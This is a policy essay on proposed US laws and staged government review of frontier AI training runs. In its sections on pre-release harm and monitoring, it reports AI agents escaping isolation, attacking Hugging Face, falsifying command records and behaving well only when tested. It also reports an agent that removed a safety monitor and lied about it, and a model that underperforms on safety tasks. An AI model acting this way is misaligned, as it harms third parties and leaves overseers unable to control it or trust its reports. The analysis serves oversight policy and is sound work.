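The permanent ban raises a different problem, because officials would have to judge before a run whether it might produce a superintelligence. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range" of domains, a description some people might apply to models already on sale. The version they announced when they introduced the bill covers systems that exceed humans across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers systems able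 to destroy or disempower humanity. This wording is narrower but still depends on abilities that developers cannot predict reliably.

Both versions of the bill remain in committee, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They would lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter, wants a pause at the top of the agenda. President Trump opposes this kind of oversight, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

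### Powers to stop a dangerous model

The Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte are sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Like any release gate, this power would not address dangers during training, but officials could test a finished model instead of relying on forecasts.

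In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first part concerns the governance of frontier AI. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House that summer. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By mid-October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if it has not passed by then.

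Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder for the government to intervene. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each large developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This would prevent other agencies from issuing an order like the one that affected Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department, which was behind that order, would need a judge to suspend a model.

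The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. It must also threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has yet done that much harm. The power might still have been useful, since a judge could act on a risk before any damage occurred.

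The word "imminent" may limit the power more than the dollar figure does. A 2 percent chance of a 50-billion-dollar loss is an expected loss of 1 billion dollars, about seven times the cost of the 14-day halt in the earlier example, but a judge might well decide that such a loss is not imminent. Requiring imminence protects developers from officials who exaggerate, but it also excludes the unlikely disasters that worry many supporters of approval.

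Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Some critics think it covers too much. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, objects to the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations because current frontier models use about 100 times as much compute. Using the figures in the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations cost about 14 million dollars. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework behind the draft, which Anthropic published in June. The framework covers a developer only if it also earns more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spends more than 1 billion on AI research. If the bill keeps this test, it would cover few small companies. Press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no such test, so the objection is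 stronger against that bill.

Anthropic has confirmed that it is circulating the draft, but in early November the draft was still private and no member of Congress had introduced it. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the draft bill became public, Amodei proposed going well beyond it. His first principle is that developers should assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, begin using it internally, or release it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

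The third principle would place outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. The fourth would require a waiting period before a new model could help build its successors. The fifth would have an agency set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on compute, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for them.

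The essay and the draft bill also conflict on state law. The draft would override some state rules on AI safety, while Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He also says complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. No member of Congress has yet turned the five principles into a bill.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a developer could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. Embedded evaluators partly address this problem, because they can compare a report with what engineers are doing.

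Hot Air alleges that Anthropic's associates dominate the organisations that would do these evaluations. It offers no good evidence that Anthropic controls their findings, but there are few experts and many of them know one another. The draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator might still judge a client leniently to be hired again. An AI agency could avoid this problem by choosing the evaluators itself, as Norway's finance ministry does for public works, and charging the developer a fee.

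Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects more broadly that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei does call for a defined administrative process, but without deadlines, published reasons and an appeal, that process could resemble the unexplained order that took Fable 5 offline.

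### Sixty to ninety days before building a successor

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may be used to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of humans losing control.

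In that publication, Anthropic said that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 60-to-90-day wait covers about half to three-quarters of a doubling. If the best models could handle a ten-hour task when the wait began, the trend would reach about 14 hours after 60 days and 17 hours after 90. Reviewers would therefore finish while the model was still close to the frontier.

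The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because people and older models could keep working. Suppose developing the next model takes 120 days with the old model's help and would take less time with the new model's. The table shows the total time with and without a wait.

| Speed of work with the new model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 80 days | 100 days | 110 days |
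| 5 times as fast | 24 days | 72 days | 96 days |
| 100 times as fast | 1 day | 61 days | 90 days |

A 60-day wait delays research by 20 days if the new model helps only a little, but if the model helps enormously, the wait prevents it from producing a successor almost overnight. This is an advantage over a fixed pause, because the rule has a large effect only when AI is greatly speeding up research.

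The wait limits how often new generations can appear but not how large each improvement is. With a 60-day wait and almost instant development, a company could produce about six generations a year. If each generation doubled the model's abilities, those abilities would grow 64-fold in a year, compared with eightfold at one doubling every four months. A 90-day wait would allow about 16-fold growth. An agency that wanted no more than three doublings a year would need to extend the wait to about 120 days or use its power to block a particular model.

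Reviewers could spend the first weeks running standard tests for hacking, biological knowledge and deception. Meanwhile, employees could use the model for work unrelated to its successors, and reviewers could check the records of that work for sabotage. Suppose they examine 500 tasks a day and the model sabotages one in 10,000. They would have about a 50 percent chance of seeing at least one sabotaged task during Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, 95 percent in 60 days and 99 percent in 90.

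Reviewers may see a sabotaged task without recognising it. If they notice only one in ten of the sabotaged tasks they see, their chance of catching the model falls to 26 percent over 60 days and 36 percent over 90. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be even harder to catch. The review also has to allow time for repairs, because a company that changes a model on day 55 has to test it again.

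The rule needs a careful definition of "significantly more capable". If it meant at least 20 percent better than the previous model, a developer could train five models, each 15 percent better than the last, and double capability without having to wait. Officials could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. Amodei would exempt some safety and security work. This makes sense but leaves another gap, because research that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more useful for building the next one.

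### What American law allows

Congress can require licences for dangerous work, as it does for nuclear reactors, but an agency would have trouble creating a licence for AI training on its own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges need not accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A statute that explicitly covers training runs and specifies what officials must find before they stop one would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a licence based on a strained reading of export law.

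Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a law for failing to do so, and it rejected one such challenge in 2025. The Sanders–Casar bill may face another, because it would let the new department's secretary adjust the definition of an advanced system every year. Under a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That requirement would protect the law in court but make it slow to adapt.

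A developer could also argue that a training licence restricts free speech. Some appeals courts have treated computer code as speech in cases about exporting encryption software. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must quickly either allow a film or go to court and justify banning it. Running a computation on thousands of chips is further from speech than publishing the resulting weights, so the argument is stronger against a release gate than against a training gate, though it remains unsettled for both. Anthropic's draft bill resembles the *Freedman* procedure because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model.

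Ordinary administrative law would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. An agency must generally give brief reasons for refusing an application, and courts can overturn an arbitrary decision or order an agency to stop delaying. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must usually give written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the misconduct was wilful or public safety requires faster action. Congress exempted export controls from most of these rules, which is partly why the Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 with so little explanation.

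Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would also give the secretary complete access to a developer's data centres and digital systems. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that most businesses must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they face a penalty for refusing such a search. Industries with a long history of close regulation have less protection, but AI development has no such history. A law could address this requirement by letting a judge hear objections quickly while the developer preserves its records.

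Congress could still allow emergency holds. American mining law lets inspectors halt a surface mine at once if it endangers the public. The owner can then ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1981. A law on AI training could likewise let officials stop a dangerous run within minutes, then require them to defend the decision within days.

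## The argument for staged government review, premise by premise

The case for approving training runs in stages rests on five premises, which its supporters seldom state together:

1. A frontier model can do serious harm before its release.
2. Each stage of training yields evidence that separates safe runs from dangerous ones.
3. A public agency can judge that evidence in time and stay independent of the companies.
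4. Holding a run lowers the total risk instead of passing the lead to a less careful developer.
5. The gain is worth the delay.

The argument depends on all five premises. If models were harmless until release, a review before release would be enough. If the evidence or the agency were poor, the reviews would do little but add delay. If holding up a project mainly helped reckless rivals, it would make everyone less safe.

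### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran GPT-5.6 and an unreleased research model in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full ability. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, running code and using tools on its own. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

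Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reconstructed what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

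OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its agents four days later. The research model that did most of the damage was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release review would have covered it.

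This establishes the premise, but not that governments need to approve training runs. Rules on containment, backed by inspections, might have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had plenty of warning. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's account as a failure to notice or act on several such signs. A rule requiring developers to stop after an alert and notify a regulator would have interrupted the agents two weeks before the attack, without requiring developers to hold a licence.

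But somebody must also decide when it is safe to start again. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July, repaired it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to communicate and reach the internet. A reviewer with the power to delay the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing in the store for the previous two months. The reviewer would have needed to read the logs, though, because the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages, according to OpenAI.

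The incident is therefore better evidence for a compulsory hold point after a serious alert than for an approval before every run. It also shows a risk of staged review, because the agents had their safeguards off for the kind of test that a reviewer would demand before a gate. A government that requires more of these tests must also make sure companies can contain them.

### Models that recognise a test

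A model that can detect when someone is testing it may behave well in the test and badly afterwards, which makes a government review that relies on the test less informative.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models took fewer covert actions when aware that they were being tested, so some of that improvement may disappear in real use.

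These models are well behind the current frontier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the problem to get worse, predicting "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" and further decline in the main methods of checking a model's behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*).

An invented example shows how much this could weaken a gate. Suppose one checkpoint in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the safe ones. About 2.3 percent of the checkpoints that pass are dangerous. If half of the dangerous checkpoints that the test would have flagged now recognise the test and behave well, the figure rises to 6.6 percent. That is still lower than the 10 percent expected with no test, but reviewers who assumed that the test worked as designed would underestimate the risk by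 almost two-thirds.

### Reasoning that monitors can no longer read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that an automatic monitor caught 95 percent of cheating on a set of programming tasks when it read the reasoning, and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. But written reasoning is often incomplete. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions and examined the cases where models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

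It is harder to show that the monitoring problem is growing than that it exists. In late 2025, Guan and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, had not materially reduced how well monitors could read a model's reasoning. A year later, OpenAI stated that its models had become "increasingly difficult to monitor" as they grew more capable, but gave no figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the lack of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra alarming. If models keep becoming harder to monitor as they grow more capable, later gates will rest on weaker evidence than earlier ones.

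The July incident provides evidence on both sides. Investigators could work out what had happened largely because the agents had written openly about cheating in their reasoning. But some agents had learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

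Reviewers also cannot rely on a model's reports on its own work. In October OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #194* that Astra also underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that underperformed in the same way on a test of dangerous abilities would look less capable than it was.

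Supporters of staged review can reply that much of the useful evidence does not depend on the model's honesty. Reviewers can attack the isolated system themselves, check that alerts reach someone who can stop the run, and inspect what the training rewarded. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because test flights did not crash. This reply supports part of the premise, since the stages of a training run can show whether a company controls its system. They are much less reliable for showing whether the model is safe without those controls.

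### Can a public agency judge the evidence?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered whether drug regulation could serve as a template for regulating AI. They examined approval regulation, in which a government licence depends at least partly on experiments that meet a minimum standard. They found several ways in which it fits frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to some of the harms, risks can spread from one party to others, and many companies take part in building and using a model.

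Each of these difficulties affects what an agency would have to judge. Another week of training can change a model, unlike a drug's active ingredient, which stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy. People in a drug trial consent to the risk, but Hugging Face had not consented to any when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Carpenter and Ezell recommended that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests, though they did not rule out approval. Their advice fits Belfield's plan to begin with notification better than it fits an immediate licence.

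The investigation of the July attack gives some idea of how much time a review needs. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR believes it could take weeks or months to investigate fully, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. A reviewer would have to answer the same questions before letting a company restart, and a 14-day hold may be too short for that.

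A larger team could do more in a 14-day hold. Fifty qualified reviewers would have 500 working days between them, while the three researchers had at most 18 on OpenAI's premises. However, adding reviewers does not help if they must wait for the same experiment to finish, and hiring 50 people with the right skills would take years while AI companies compete for them. Shorter tests may be enough for a finished model. The government's further tests of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks.

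Independence is a separate problem. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside researchers could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this had influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators embedded in companies face similar limits, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

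A public agency with a legal right to see the evidence would not need an invitation from the companies. Diario TI compares the arrangement Amodei wants for embedded evaluators to banking supervision, in which officials monitor a bank without depending on its goodwill. But an agency would depend on politicians for its budget and leaders, and the US administration has already stopped its own model testers from publishing their findings. An agency could probably become independent of the companies more easily than of the White House. Fixed terms for its leaders, published reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal to a court would help protect its independence from both.

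This premise is the furthest from being true today. No government has shown it can judge an unfinished frontier model within a few weeks, although nothing suggests that a well-staffed agency with full access could not do so.

### Would a hold only help the competition?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up, but also that giving up the technology would put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The second point supports the competition objection to slowing down, which is that if careful developers wait and others do not, the most capable models will come from people who take fewer precautions.

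The strength of the objection depends on how far behind the others are. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had made similar estimates slightly earlier. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months, and in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates compare public models, so a company that keeps its best model private for months may have a larger lead than estimated.

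Both sides use these figures. Opponents of holds point out that a six-month lead could disappear quickly, and that no American law can make a Chinese company stop. Supporters reply that a country six months ahead can wait two weeks and stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause but thinks democracies can slow down while they restrict chip exports. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, particularly because a company that is good at catching up may have more trouble advancing the frontier on its own.

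How much staged review erodes a lead over rivals depends on the number and length of the holds. Three 14-day holds total 42 days, or 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months. Two 90-day holds in a year would use up all of a six-month lead. Holds can also slow the followers, who learn from the leader's published work and train their models on the answers its models give. A review that forces a company to protect its weights also makes it harder for a rival to close the gap by stealing them.

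Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading developer's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a review would reduce this to 1.4 percent. If a less careful rival took the lead instead, the chance would be 6 percent. A hold for review then lowers total risk if it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than about 13 percentage points. A single two-week hold probably meets that condition when the rival is six months behind, but it may not when the rival is three weeks behind and free to continue.

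The premise is therefore stronger for a law than for a company acting alone, since a national rule would also bind the domestic rivals that are closest behind. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki also thinks that OpenAI cannot do enough by itself and that enforcing formal safety standards will require international coordination. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards has the same purpose, although InfoCom notes that the company did not specify how they would be enforced or what governments would do. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each country could use it to learn about the other's accidents, but the agreement does not require either to pause a training run.

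### Which number decides the answer

The earlier inequality compares the expected gain from a review with the cost of delay and of wrongly stopping sound projects. This example applies it to one 14-day hold before reinforcement learning. In the middle case, the run has a 2 percent chance of still having a serious flaw after the company's own checks, reviewers catch 30 percent of such flaws, and each one they miss costs $30 billion. The delay costs $137 million, as in the earlier example with idle chips and a lost lead. Reviewers wrongly stop 5 percent of sound runs, at a cost of $1 billion each.

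The expected gain is then 180 million dollars and the expected cost 186 million, so the hold almost breaks even. All of the input values are guesses, and the table shows how the result changes when one varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Net gain at low value, in millions | Net gain at high value, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | −142 | 537 |
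| Share of flaws caught | 10% | 30% | 60% | −126 | 174 |
| Loss from a flaw | $1 billion | $30 billion | $1 trillion | −180 | 5,814 |
| Cost of the delay | $20 million | $137 million | $400 million | 111 | −269 |
| Sound runs wrongly stopped | 1% | 5% | 15% | 33 | −104 |

Every input can change the answer, but the size of the loss matters far more than the rest, because informed people disagree about it by a factor of a thousand or more. If the worst plausible loss is $1 billion, review would not justify the middle estimate of the cost of delay, even if 8 percent of runs were flawed and the reviewer caught every flaw. If the loss could be $1 trillion, even a rather poor reviewer would be worth having.

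The case for stopping runs depends on the risk of disasters much worse than any that AI has yet caused. If the attack on Hugging Face cost 100 million dollars in all, then with the other middle values, preventing attacks of that size would be worth only 600,000 dollars per hold. Supporters take the July attack as evidence that much worse disasters are more likely than they seemed. Sceptics can answer that its damage was limited and that OpenAI has since strengthened its containment.

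A government can avoid part of this dispute by making holds cheaper. If the idle chips can be used for other work and rivals have to pause at the same stages, the delay might cost 20 million dollars. If the agency also wrongly stops only 1 percent of sound runs, the hold is worth its cost once the loss exceeds about 5 billion dollars, compared with 31 billion in the middle case.

Other critics consider these holds far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that once AI systems start to build their own successors, they would need six more generations to reach a decisive level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even 60 to 90 days would let progress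 accelerate dramatically. The inequality compares a hold only with no hold, so it does not rebut this objection. Someone who thinks the loss could be human extinction should compare the hold with a much longer pause or a ban.

### Danger that appears only after later training

A model can pass a review after pretraining and then become dangerous during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's incident report gives an example of how much this later training matters. On 19 July, agents based on an internal model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. The model is from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI calls it distinct because it went through different later training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

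An approval should therefore cover a stated amount and type of further training, and lapse if the developer goes beyond it. Reviewing every small change would be unworkable, since a company may train dozens of variants from one pretrained model. American reactor licences offer a partial solution by specifying which changes need approval. For AI, a company might be free to change a model's tone but need approval to let it work unsupervised for days. A change that looks harmless can still have unexpected effects, so the agency would also need to retest some variants at random.

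When a review finds a danger in one variant of a model, the hold should extend to related models until someone has checked them. OpenAI did this itself on 25 July, when it stopped training and using both the research model and models derived from it. Such a hold is impossible once a company has published the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. A review before publication therefore has to test copies that the reviewers have deliberately trained to be dangerous.

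### A run split to stay under a threshold

If a law requires approval for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a developer could avoid it by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then starting a new run from that checkpoint with another 9 × 10²⁵. A rule that adds up all the computing behind a set of weights would count 1.8 × 10²⁶ and require approval. It would not cover a small model trained on the answers of a large one unless the total included the large model's training, but then it would also cover a student's project trained on the answers of a public chatbot.

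A threshold based on perplexity has its own loophole, which is that a developer near the limit could use longer tokens to appear further from it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In the earlier example, a model gave three tokens a combined probability of 1/64, for a perplexity of 4. If the same passage were split into six tokens with the same combined probability, the perplexity would be 2, although the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring perplexity per character would close this loophole, but developers could still improve a model's reasoning without changing its perplexity.

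A threshold is therefore safer for deciding which companies must report their work than for deciding which runs are dangerous. A government could require a company that spends billions of dollars on frontier AI to report all its large training jobs, however it divides them. An agency could then choose which to examine. Supposedly separate companies might still split a run among themselves, but they would need to share weights or data, which leaves records that an inspector can look for.

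### An agency that never refuses

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". An agency that approves everything catches no flaws, so in the inequality the public loses from the delay and gets no direct benefit. The public may also be less safe if customers, insurers and politicians relax because an official has approved the project. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar failure in other industries, where engineers call a safety case written only to confirm a decision "paper safety".

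But a record without refusals doesn't prove that an agency is useless. If 5 percent of runs are seriously flawed and the agency catches half of those, it has a 60 percent chance of refusing none of its first 20 applications. The chance of refusing none of the first 100 is still about 8 percent. Companies may also withdraw or repair weak applications before a decision, as drug companies do when they abandon a medicine between trials. With only a few developers and perhaps a dozen large runs a year, the public could wait a long time for statistical proof of whether the agency works.

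There are faster ways to find out. The agency could publish how many runs it sent back, what the developers changed, and how many applications they withdrew. An independent body could also plant flaws in practice safety cases or test models and see whether the reviewers found them. If they missed most of them, the government would have a reason to change the reviewers or close the gate without waiting for a disaster.

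The political risk remains that companies will help to write a weak law, which would give them good reason to praise the agency that administers it. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that Anthropic's lobbying has supported weaker oversight than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends in his essays. An approval should at least not protect a developer from lawsuits, as Amodei accepts, so that a company with a lenient regulator still has a reason to be careful.

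### A hold on a model that defenders need

The safeguards on hosted AI models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack because they could not distinguish its staff from attackers. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, this let the company reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events without sending stolen passwords to anyone else. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access.

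No government had held those models back, but a hold could have the same effect. Attackers would keep using whatever they already had while defenders waited for a better tool. In June, the Commerce Department's order took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair security flaws. A fair calculation of the harm from a hold has to include the break-ins that such a model would have prevented in that time, which could far outweigh the cost of idle chips.

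The obvious remedy is to let selected defenders use the model during the review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This works if the main danger is misuse by criminals. An attacker could still steal a defender's account, and the agency would have to choose defenders by published rules so that small companies and hospitals were not left out. But if reviewers held the model because it had escaped from its test environment or deceived its operators, limiting access to well-meaning users would not make it safe. Defenders would then have to use it inside strict containment, for example to examine copies of software with no connection to a live network, or use an older model until the developer had fixed the problem.
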